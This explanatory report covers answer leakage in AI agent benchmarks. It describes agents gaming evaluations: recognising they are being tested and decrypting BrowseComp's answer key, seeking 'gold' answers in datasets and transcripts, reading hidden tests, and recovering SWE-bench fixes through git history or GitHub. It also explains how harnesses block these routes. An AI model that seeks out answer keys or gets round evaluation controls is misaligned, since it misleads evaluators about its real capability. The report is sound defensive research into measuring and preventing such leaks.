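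When an answer is hard to find but easy to check, grading is easy, but a leaked answer is also very useful to an agent. The agent may need hundreds of searches to find the right name, but only one or two to confirm it after seeing it in a leak.

Anyone can download the BrowseComp file, but reading its contents requires a key, which is the benchmark's canary string. The string also keeps the data out of training, as long as every copy retains it and every developer filters for it.

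Encryption adds protection during the test. The encrypted file contains none of the words in the question, so an agent that searches for the clues will not find it. If the agent opens the file anyway, it sees only meaningless characters. But everyone who runs the benchmark has to decrypt the questions, so OpenAI published the key and the decryption code. Encryption therefore keeps agents from reading the answers by accident, but an agent can still decrypt them on purpose.

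The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* dismisses Anthropic's account of an AI model decrypting the answers as "disinformation" for this reason. The objection is fair as a point about cryptography, since the model did not break a cipher. For the benchmark, it matters more that the model looked for the key, because this encryption only protects the answers from agents that don't.

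### Claude Opus 4.6 and the decrypted answers

Anthropic published *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* in March 2026, a month after the model's release. It mainly concerns a multi-agent setup, in which a coordinating agent with no tools divides the work among subagents that can search the web, open pages and run code. An improved detection system flagged 11 of the 1,266 problems because the answer had come from benchmark material. Nine were ordinary leaks from sources such as papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In the other two, the model inferred that it was being tested, identified BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

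The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how this happened in one case. The model had processed around 30 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and had searched dozens of sites in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it noted how specific the question was and began to suspect a test. It considered whether the question might have no answer and be meant to check if an AI would admit it couldn't find one. It also checked 122 of GAIA's public questions for a match, ruled that benchmark out, and tried others until it reached BrowseComp.

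The model then found the public code and the key, and wrote its own program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool could not open the official file because it was in the wrong format, so the model found another copy on Hugging Face that the tool could read, and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

In the first case, the model confirmed the decrypted answer on the web before submitting it. In the second, it submitted the answer directly. BrowseComp answers are easy to check by design, so confirming one shows little about whether the model could have found it. Someone who read only the end of the first transcript might still take it for a normal success, because the answer had proper sources.

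Anthropic believes this is the first documented case of a model identifying an unnamed benchmark and then solving the evaluation itself. The model had some help because it already knew of BrowseComp from its training, and leaving a benchmark's name out of the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge.

Opus 4.6 tried and failed to access benchmark material on another 16 problems, for example because a file was not in text format or a site required a login. On four of these, the search for the benchmark completely replaced the search for the answer and the model never gave a usable answer, so the strategy can also lower a score.

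Anthropic argues that the pattern is reproducible because 18 runs independently arrived at the same strategy. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6 but weaker evidence about agents in general, since all the runs used that model. Recognising a test, at least, is common among models. The Decoder cites a study by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and Apollo Research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at telling agentic tests from real tasks.

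Anthropic doesn't consider the behaviour a security problem, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. Whether it counts as cheating is debatable under AISI's definition, which concerns forbidden or out-of-scope actions. It clearly counts under CAISI's, because an agent that decrypts the answer key has not shown that it can find obscure facts. Evaluators could remove the ambiguity by forbidding agents to look for benchmark material, but this would also tell the agents they are taking a test.

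### One agent or several

Anthropic found unintended solutions on 0.24% of problems with a single agent and 0.87% with several. A team of subagents runs more searches and follows more ideas at once, so it probably has more chances to come across benchmark material or look for it.

But the evidence for this effect is weak. The percentages correspond to 3 and 11 problems. If both setups were equally prone to leaks, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 also describes the three single-agent cases as additional cases that an earlier detection system missed. If the earlier system caught any, the 0.24% excludes them.

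The difference is much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a somewhat weaker model that Anthropic released in the same month. Its *System Card* (2026) lists 9 additional cases with a single agent and 11 with several. Using several agents may still increase leaks, but a factor of nearly four is probably not typical.

### What the leaks did to the score

Opus 4.6's original multi-agent score was 86.81%, which is 1,099 correct answers out of 1,266. Anthropic added the leaking pages to its blocklist and ran the 11 flagged problems again. The model still solved 8 of them, so it lost only three correct answers:

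$$\frac{1099}{1266} = 86.81\%, \qquad \frac{1099 - 3}{1266} = 86.57\%, \qquad \frac{1099 - 11}{1266} = 85.94\%.$$

The second figure is the corrected score, and the third is the score Anthropic would have reported if it had marked every flagged answer wrong. The model used leaked answers on 11 problems but seems to have depended on them for only 3, so counting all 11 would have overstated the effect on the score more than threefold.

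For the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked every flagged answer wrong instead of rerunning the problems, so the four corrections don't all measure the same thing.

| Run | Problems flagged | Treatment | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Run again, 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
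| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Run again, 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Both Opus scores fell by three problems. The single agent lost credit for every leaked answer, including any it could have found by itself, while the multi-agent system lost credit only for the problems it failed on a rerun. If Anthropic had also rerun the single agent's three problems, that agent's score would probably have fallen by less.

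Sonnet 4.6 failed 6 of its 11 problems without the leaks, twice as many as Opus 4.6. This may mean that weaker models depend more on leaked answers, though 11 problems per model are too few to establish that. Losing 6 problems should lower Sonnet's score by 0.47 percentage points, but its published scores differ by 0.55, which corresponds to 7 problems.

A single rerun is also a noisy test of whether a correct answer depended on the leak. If Opus 4.6 could solve each of the 11 problems nine times out of ten without a leak, it would still fail about one of them in a rerun, and the correction would wrongly attribute that failure to the leak. A rerun can also fail to detect that an answer depended on the leak, because an updated blocklist may still miss a copy of the answer.

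### Other agents that went looking

Pang and colleagues found similar behaviour in other agents on BrowseComp. In one attempt, the agent noted that the question was probably from a benchmark and then searched for its exact wording. The search results displayed an answer that the agent had already found elsewhere. Encryption does not prevent this, because the agent receives the question in plain text and can find any unencrypted copy that someone has posted.

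In several other attempts, the agents made clear what they were after. The tool they used for opening pages lets an agent state what it wants from the page, and these requests are preserved in the transcripts:

- One agent opened a Hugging Face record because it thought the record might contain the answer. The answer appeared there under labels such as "gold" and "reference", and the agent cited the record as its source.
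- Another saw a "ground truth" answer from a research paper in its search results. It then opened the paper and asked for the ground truth answer to its question.
- A third asked a paper's web page for the full benchmark question and any answer. It got the correct answer and a description of how an earlier agent had reached it on a second attempt.
- A fourth guessed that its question came from DeepHalluBench, a different benchmark, and that the files might include the answers. It downloaded the data and found its question there.

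A filter for the name BrowseComp is well suited to stopping an agent like Opus 4.6, which had to find pages about the benchmark before it could get the answer key. The filter may miss a dataset that contains the same question under another name, as in the last example.

Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested only after a long and unsuccessful search, but some of these agents turned to benchmark material much sooner. One opened published evaluation logs by the ninth entry in its transcript, after writing that the dataset might contain the puzzle. Limiting how long an agent may search would not prevent all such cases.

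Finding the answer does not guarantee credit. One agent read the GitHub issue about the misspelt surname and repeated the correction in its reasoning, but the grader marked the attempt wrong, and Pang and colleagues don't explain why.

Pang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate different kinds of leak, so they can't show how common deliberate searching is. Their leakage rates of 2.1% to 11.2% can't show this either, because they include cases where agents came across an answer by accident. The rates also aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.87%, because Anthropic already had a blocklist and counted only answers that came from benchmark material. In both studies, however, the agents still solved many of the leaked problems after the researchers blocked the leaks.

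One reason may be that strong models can already answer some of the questions without searching. When Pang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 BrowseComp questions with no web access or local files, it answered up to 28% of them. Open models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 1.5% on average. GPT-5.5 may have seen some of the answers in training, or it may have learned enough to guess them from the clues. Either way, a leaked copy adds little on those questions, though answering from memory is not the kind of research BrowseComp was meant to test.

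### Leaks from one agent to another

Some of what agents find comes from other agents' published transcripts. The evaluation logs that Pang and colleagues' agent opened so early also recorded whether the earlier answer was correct, so they could serve as an answer key. In another attempt, an agent found a transcript on GitHub in which a different model had answered the same question. It opened the page that displays the file and then the raw file, and both contained the answer.

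Research on leaks can also expose answers. The appendix in which Pang and colleagues describe these attempts prints several BrowseComp answers, in one case next to distinctive phrases from the question. An agent that searches for those phrases could find the answer in the paper. Anthropic's post has a section for a canary string, but that does not stop an agent from finding the post during a test.

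Agents can also leave traces on the web without anyone publishing a transcript. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* describes shopping sites that turn each search into a permanent page, even when no product matches, apparently to attract visitors from search engines. The words of an agent's query become part of the page's public web address, where other agents can see what an earlier one was looking for. In Anthropic's example, the query concerned the date of an anonymous eighth-grader's first blog post, from October 2006, and an anxiety attack while watching *The Ring*.

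The addresses of some of these pages include an earlier agent's guesses, which could save a later agent some work or lead it to the same mistake. The pages don't contain the answers, but they can reveal that the question is a test. One agent correctly concluded that several AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle and left their queries on commercial websites. Anthropic has not reported that any of these pages changed an answer, so for now they are only a possible source of leaks.

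The problem is likely to grow, because each run can add new pages and a new search may match pages from several earlier runs. These pages are difficult to block because they don't need to mention the benchmark and their wording varies with each agent's queries. A filter for the exact question would miss most of them.

Agents may also share answers with each other directly. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective and three co-authors reported in September 2026 that agents had shared answers on a public wiki during a web-retrieval task (discussed in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*).

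Evaluators can keep their own transcripts off the open web by encrypting them or sharing them only on request, but they can't control what other evaluators publish or what a shopping site does with a query. Restricting transcripts also makes outside checks harder. A benchmark with a fixed document collection, such as BrowseComp-Plus, avoids this problem because the agent's searches never reach the public web.

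## Fixed document collections in place of the live web

Some benchmarks replace the live web with a fixed collection of saved documents, which the agent searches through a retriever, the software that selects documents for each query. Evaluators can keep the retriever unchanged, so the same query returns the same documents in every run. They also have the whole collection, so an auditor can list everything the agent could have read. Researchers have long tested search engines on fixed collections. HotpotQA and AcquaBench use them too, but BrowseComp-Plus allows the closest comparison with the live web because it reuses the questions from BrowseComp, a live-web benchmark.

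### How BrowseComp-Plus chose its documents

BrowseComp's encrypted file contains the questions and answers but not the web pages that support them. To find these pages, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to search for a page supporting each clue. For 124 of the 1,266 questions, o3 produced no usable evidence. The researchers dropped these and another 137 for which they could not download every page that o3 cited, in some cases because o3 had made up the address.

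Fourteen university students spent over 400 hours checking the other 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the documents together answered the whole question. If the evidence fell short, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of these questions, 830 passed. The students also labelled the "gold" documents, which contain the answer itself, sometimes only implicitly. For example, if the answer is 7, the gold document might be a researcher's web page that lists seven publications.

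The collection also needed distractors, documents that look relevant but do not answer the question. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers saved up to 100 Google results for each simpler question. For example, a question about a fictional character who talks to the audience and had a short-lived TV show would bring in pages about many other such characters. The finished collection has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words each. Each question has an average of 6.1 supporting documents, 2.9 of them gold, and 76 distractors.

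### Why the collection may contain the answer

BrowseComp-Plus tests whether an agent can follow the clues to the right documents and combine what they say, so the gold documents are not leaks. Most of the difficulty is in finding them. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with a simple retriever.

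A copy of the question with its labelled answer would remove this difficulty, because the agent could find it by searching for the words of the question. In the footbridge example, a newspaper report of the opening is evidence, but the posted answer sheet is a leak even though it gives the same year.

A genuine document can also be off limits. Suppose a question asks whether an employee could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave, and the agent relies on a report from March 12. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) calls a correct answer reached this way "state-invalid correct." The paper's scoring program, also called GroundEval, compares the agent's transcript with a list of what the agent was allowed to use and when. In one case study, two language models acting as judges gave a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, but GroundEval gave it 0 because the agent had never retrieved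 the document on which the answer depended. This kind of scoring requires a record of each document's date and access rights, which is practical for a fixed collection but not for the whole web.

### How much the retriever changes the score

Chen and colleagues compared several retrievers. BM25, the simple one, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a language model that turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their lists are to the query's, so it can match passages that express the same idea in different words. With either retriever, the agent sees the beginning of each of the top five documents. For the peer-reviewed version, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), Chen, Ma and colleagues also ran each model without search.

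| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% |

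Replacing BM25 with a better retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, more than doubled the scores of both Claude models and changed the ranking. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than both Claude models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with Qwen3-Embedding-8B it scored lower than all four. Agents from different companies often use different search engines on the live web, so people could easily mistake such an effect for a difference between the models.

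Without searching, GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the questions and o3 just under a fifth. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained on BrowseComp. A fixed collection can keep an agent from finding copies of the test, but it can't stop a model from using answers it has already learned.

Later systems have scored higher. Wizwand's *Web-based Question Answering on BrowseComp-plus*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5 with a retriever from the company Mixedbread at 78.4% in January 2026. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better. Small models still score very low. In *CAFE* (2026), a new training method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.4% to 7.7%, counting only exact matches with the stored answer.

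Even with fixed documents, a score can change if the grader changes. BrowseComp-Plus originally used GPT-4.1 to judge answers, but OpenAI could withdraw that model. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* therefore added Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download and keep, and gives it priority for new entries. The change of grader probably explains why Wizwand lists GPT-5 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B at 71.7% instead of 70.1%, even though the number of searches and the share of evidence found are the same.

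### What the live web offers that a fixed collection lacks

No new copy of the test can enter a frozen collection, and neither can another agent's transcript or a shopping page built from an earlier query. Other researchers can repeat a run years later without paying for a commercial search service. But the benchmark can't test whether an agent can find recent information, and the agent can only use sources that someone else chose.

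The choice of documents also affects which questions remain. Chen and colleagues dropped 436 of BrowseComp's questions, about a third. They removed 42 because they required distances from Google Maps, which saved pages cannot replace. They removed many others because neither o3 nor the students could document the answer, so the remaining questions may be easier than average. They acknowledge that the supporting pages may favour sources that o3 finds easily, and that the collection leaves out interactive pages, multimedia and some PDFs.

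Relevant documents are also much more common in the collection than on the web. With 830 questions and an average of 6.1 supporting documents each, up to 5% of the collection is evidence for some question. To test whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until the collection was almost a hundred times as large. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With BM25, it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, perhaps because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare.

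The researchers conclude that the original size is adequate, since the better retriever stayed ahead. But its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 with the larger collection, so the small one may exaggerate how much a good retriever helps. They also tested only two weak agents, which averaged fewer than two searches per question. GPT-5 searched more than 20 times and might have coped better with the extra documents.

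GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, between its scores with the two retrievers. A BrowseComp-Plus score therefore isn't directly equivalent to a score on the live web.

### Leaks within the collection

If a question repeats an unusual phrase from its source, a single keyword search may find that source. BrowseComp-Plus seems to have little of this problem. When Chen and colleagues used BM25 to search for the full text of each question, the top five results contained only 1.2% of the supporting documents. BM25 ranks documents by matching words, so it should have found far more if the questions repeated their sources' wording.

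File names can also reveal answers, as can grading metadata such as a list of gold documents stored beside the collection. A retriever that returns only text hides the file system, but an agent with a command line can list every file it has permission to read. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the BrowseComp-Plus documents with command-line tools and no retriever, which creates more ways for answers to leak even though the documents are the same.

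The collection might contain copies of the test, because Chen and colleagues gathered the distractors from the live web after BrowseComp's release. They consider it infeasible to judge every document by hand, but the collection, unlike the web, is small enough for an auditor to search all of it for the text of each question.

Other benchmark makers check for leaks when they create the questions. In GroundEval, a language model writes the questions without seeing the answers, and a program rejects any question that contains the answer or a document's identifier. GroundEval also limits how many questions concern the same person or type of event, so that an agent can't guess answers from patterns in the questions.

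### AGORA's rewritten questions and 413 correct transcripts

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 362 questions about workplace documents such as official reports and statistical yearbooks. The 9,664 documents are divided into eight collections, one for each professional field. The agent works at a command line without internet access and has to calculate a number from facts in several files. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.4% of the questions right.

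Guo and colleagues used an AI agent to write the questions and then test them for two kinds of leak. In a lexical leak, words in the question lead to the evidence within one or two searches. In a structural leak, the question names something the solver should have to work out. The agent replaced the leaking words with descriptions and repeated the tests. These replacements make the questions less realistic and some of them hard to read. One refers to "an upstream animal-protein group", where a financial analyst would probably name the industry.

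After the test, the researchers also checked all 413 correct transcripts from the two strongest models (215 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 198 from GPT-5.5) for shortcuts. They found none in which the agent had read the stored answer or skipped the intended reasoning. Agents searched the whole test machine in a few attempts, all of which ended in wrong answers. The correct attempts also involved substantial work, with a median of 12 tool calls for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Gemini.

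The inspection found no shortcuts in 413 successes, which is good evidence that they were rare for these two models. If it would have caught any shortcut, this result suggests a true rate below about 0.7%. Guo and colleagues add that 56 of the questions were solved by no model, and 172 by at most two, which they consider inconsistent with a shortcut that works across the benchmark. That argument is weaker against leaks in individual questions, which might help only a few models.

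In a further experiment on 104 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% with only the relevant collection available. It did about as well (56.7%) with all eight collections in labelled folders, but scored only 38.5% with every document in a single folder. The folder names probably helped it find the right documents, though a folder with nearly 10,000 files is also harder to browse. Such labels would be a leak in a benchmark where choosing the right field is part of the task, but they aren't one here because the standard test already gives the agent the right collection.

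Changing the scaffold had almost as large an effect. On the same 104 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 68.3% with the OpenHands scaffold, 13.5 points more than with the simpler standard one. Scores from the same collection are therefore comparable only if the agents also use the same scaffold.

### How Agent Retrieval Bench checks for giveaways

The same problems arise when the documents are computer code. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests whether a system can find the files a programmer would need to read, without asking it to write the fix. Its 427 cases come from 25 software projects. In 345 cases there are correct files to find, and in the other 82 the right response is that no file in the project will help. For the 345, Qin and Xie froze each project as it stood before the change that resolved the problem, so the collection doesn't contain the corrected code.

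Qin and Xie then checked the queries for four direct giveaways: the exact path of a correct file, the text of the fix, the identifier of the change that introduced it, and automatically generated suggestions or review notes. They found none, but subtler clues remain. In one case, the query is an error message that mentions `debug_test.go`, and removing "_test" from that name gives the correct file, `debug.go`. Qin and Xie keep such clues on purpose because a programmer would see the same error message. That makes the case realistic, but solving it is weak evidence of skill at searching code.

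They also measured how directly a query points to its target:

$$d = \frac{|Q \cap H|}{\max(1, \min(|Q|, |H|))}.$$

$Q$ is the set of words in the query, excluding file paths, and $H$ is the set of words in the correct files' paths and in the names of relevant functions or other code elements. If $Q$ has 40 words, $H$ has 5, and they share 2, then $d$ is 0.4. Based mainly on this measure, Qin and Xie classified 96 cases as primarily direct matches. All 96 come from two tasks with 186 cases between them, so direct clues are common in those tasks. Even with these clues, the best method found only 74% of the correct files for the 96 cases within its top 20 results.

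The cases with no correct file show another way a benchmark's design can reveal the right response. In 50 of them, the project's maintainers had traced a real problem to a cause outside the project. Qin and Xie created the other 32 by pairing a problem with the wrong project. They tested a simple word-matching method that returns nothing when its best match is poor. It recognised all 32 artificial cases but only 34% of the real ones. Allowing the method to return nothing raised its overall success rate from 46.1% to 49.6% when the artificial cases were included, but lowered it from 49.9% to 29.4% when they were excluded.

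## Code repositories: the fix is already in the history or on the web

The best-known coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and its successors, start from a project's files from before a fix, as Agent Retrieval Bench does. Agents can often still recover the fix, because a copy of a project usually contains much more than its current files, and the project itself is still online.

### How a bug fix becomes a test

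SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. A user describes a problem in an issue, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the original 2023 benchmark has 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it.

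The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from just before the fix was merged, and has to change the code so that it passes two sets of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while the second set checks that everything else still works. The first set comes from the pull request, which is why the benchmark's makers kept only merged requests that had also changed the project's tests, as Epoch AI notes. The programmer's original fix, called the gold patch, serves as a reference, but the agent's solution does not have to match it.

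SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 reviewed by software engineers. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

This method produces realistic tasks with ready-made tests, but it also means that someone has already solved every task in public. The fix survives in three places:

- later commits in the version history that comes with the code
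- the project's public page, which has the merged pull request and the corrected files
- newer releases of the software, including any that are already on the test machine

### Commits from the future

These projects use Git, a program that records a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of all the files, with a message and a link to the commit before it. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits. To build a task, benchmark makers usually copy the whole project and reset it to the base commit, the state just before the fix.

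*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains why the fix survives this step. A reset restores the old files and moves one pointer, but it doesn't delete any commits, and other branches and tags may still lead to the later ones. Deleting those branches and tags isn't enough either, because Git keeps a log of where they used to point and normally keeps recent commits when it clears out those that nothing points to.

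If the fix is in the repository's history, an agent can run `git log --all` to list the commits on every branch, look for a message that matches the issue, and print the fix with `git show`. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe an agent that did this in three commands on a task from the automation tool Ansible. They work at Poolside, which trains coding models, and had become suspicious when one of their models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose to about 64% over a weekend of training, which would have put it first on the leaderboard.

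*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report in which Kahn, Kreuk and colleagues described such loopholes to SWE-bench's maintainers. The maintainers had believed that their code already hid later commits, but it did not work. They thought that only a tiny fraction of runs had exploited the flaw, though nobody had yet checked the existing transcripts systematically. They then removed the later history from the benchmark's images, the ready-made copies of the test machine that evaluators download, and did more cleaning in early 2026.

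Several benchmarks built the same way kept the flaw. Adams and colleagues found it in SWE-bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench. The SWE-PolyBench team had repaired its published images but not the code for building them, so newly built images would still have the flaw. SWE-bench Multilingual no longer included the other branches, but it still had tags that could lead to the fix. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that the SWE-bench Verified images were clean but the SWE-bench Pro images still contained the gold patch.

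### Copies outside the repository

An agent with internet access can find the fix without the local history by opening the merged pull request on GitHub or downloading the corrected file. After cleaning the local copies, Adams and colleagues saw an agent try to download the Django web framework again with a thousand commits of history. When they blocked GitHub, agents searched web archives, another code host, and package registries, where programmers get software libraries.

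Package registries can leak the answer because a newer release of a library includes the fix, which is how o3 got its answer in CAISI's example. Sometimes a copy of the answer is already on the test machine. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes one model that copied the code it was supposed to write from a folder of build output, and another that recovered it from a second source directory.

It can be hard to tell whether such a search is an attempt to cheat. In one example from Adams and colleagues, an agent tried to download version 4.3 of the astronomy library Astropy. The agent had written that it wanted a much older version, from before some recent changes. Comparing a faulty function with an older version is ordinary debugging, so an auditor would have to check whether that release came out before or after the fix.

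### Cursor's audit of 731 transcripts

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, measured how often one model retrieved fixes by either route. Jain reported the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* in June 2026. The company ran Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro, and an AI auditor read the 731 transcripts to judge whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed.

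In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later commits in the local history. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix.

These percentages are hard to reconcile unless some transcripts fall into both groups. At a score of 87.1%, about 637 attempts passed and 94 failed, and the agent retrieved the fix in 63% of the passes, or about 401. If the two groups did not overlap, the agent retrieved the fix in about 482 attempts, which would have to include about 81 of the 94 failures. But an agent that copies the real fix should rarely fail. If the smaller group fell entirely within the larger one, the agent would have retrieved the fix in only about 16 of the failures.

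One agent came across a copy of SWE-bench that displayed both the hidden tests and the gold patch. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code. In a task about jq, a data-processing tool, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution.

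Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a strict harness that replaces the project's history with a single commit and restores the original history only for scoring. The harness also blocks network access, except to a list of approved package registries.

| Benchmark | Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
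| | Opus 4.8, max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| | Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| | Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| | GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| | GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| | Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. That makes the study more credible, since a company has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own score. But Cursor also has an interest in the conclusion, because Jain recommends benchmarks based on private code and names CursorBench as an example.

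The strict harness also changed comparisons between models. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points in the standard harness to 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared.

### How many of the retrieved fixes were needed

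The audit and the strict harness measure different things. The audit counts how often Opus 4.8 used a leaked fix, while the drop in its score gives an estimate of how often it depended on one:

$$87.1 \times 0.63 = 54.9, \qquad 87.1 - 73.0 = 14.1, \qquad \frac{14.1}{54.9} = 26\%.$$

About 55 points of the original score came from attempts in which the agent had retrieved the fix, but the score fell by only 14.1 points when the agent could no longer do so. This suggests that the agent needed the retrieved fix in about a quarter of those cases. If Cursor had marked all the flagged successes wrong, the score would have been 32.2%, far below the 73.0% the model reached in the strict harness.

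The calculation depends on three uncertain assumptions: that the auditor counted correctly, that the strict harness blocked every leak without blocking anything useful, and that chance affected both runs equally.

An auditor can mistake ordinary work for a leak. *FrogNano* (2026) tells a similar AI judge that reading past commits is normal and that mistaking them for the future fix is the most common cause of false alarms. Gui counts even a routine `git log --all` as honest work, although it can reveal later commits. Such mistakes would mainly affect the 9% that used the local history, since an agent that copies a merged pull request from the web leaves clearer evidence. If the true share of retrieved fixes among the successes were 40% instead of 63%, the model would have needed about 40% of those fixes.

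The strict harness may also not have blocked every leak. It allows access to package registries, which could contain a newer release with the fix unless Cursor's proxy restricts versions. The model may also reproduce some fixes from its training data. Either would make the model appear less dependent on known fixes than it was.

Blocking the web may also deprive the agent of legitimate help, such as documentation, so some of the 14.1 points may have nothing to do with leaks. VentureBeat reports that the data company Datacurve found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never took the fix from the local history in its sample of SWE-bench Pro runs. Yet both models lost 3 to 4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's strict harness. They may have been finding fixes on the web or using it for ordinary research.

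Datacurve's figures for Opus 4.6 also show how much using a leaked fix can differ from needing it. In about 25% of the successes in the sample, the model had retrieved the fix from the local history, but in Cursor's tests its score hardly changed when it couldn't do this. Either the model could have solved nearly all of those tasks without the fix, or it looked for the fix less often in Cursor's set-up. Jain notes that agents looked for the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping. Datacurve has a commercial interest too, since it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE.

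Liu and colleagues found greater dependence in a smaller test. They had Qwen3.8-27B make 60 attempts on SWE-bench Pro with the history and network open, and 60 with both closed. With open access, the model passed 39 and used leaked material in 19 of those. It found the fix in the local history in 17, fetched the source code online in 7, and read the hidden tests in 13, sometimes combining these methods. With both routes closed, it passed 30. The drop of 9 is about half the number of passes that had used leaked material. This estimate is rough because, if the two sets of attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

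### Removing the history and limiting the network

Other evaluators restrict access to the fix in different ways. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a container with no network access and no commits from after the issue. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a looser setup that blocks only GitHub. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran explains how Superconductor, which builds coding benchmarks from its customers' merged pull requests, repaired its tests.

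| Evaluator | Version history | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Replaced with one commit; original restored for scoring | Approved package registries only |
| CAIS | Original moved to a hidden folder; replaced with one commit | Open except for GitHub |
| Epoch AI | Commits after the issue removed | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Later commits removed, earlier ones kept | A controlled package service only |
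| Superconductor | Later commits removed, earlier ones kept | Open except for GitHub |

The looser arrangements leave gaps. CAIS's hidden folder stays on the test machine during the attempt, and its location is now public, so an agent that searches the whole disk could find the original history. Blocking only GitHub leaves package registries and web archives accessible. CAIS acknowledges that stronger models may find ways around its repairs.

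A thorough clean-up can also fail without anyone noticing. Liu and colleagues detach the working copy from its branch, delete every branch and tag, remove the remotes, erase the reflog, and then delete all unreachable commits. They allow any of these operations to fail so that a slow one can't stop the whole run. In one earlier training run, the clean-up was missing for 240 training steps. They now confirm that no refs or remotes remain.

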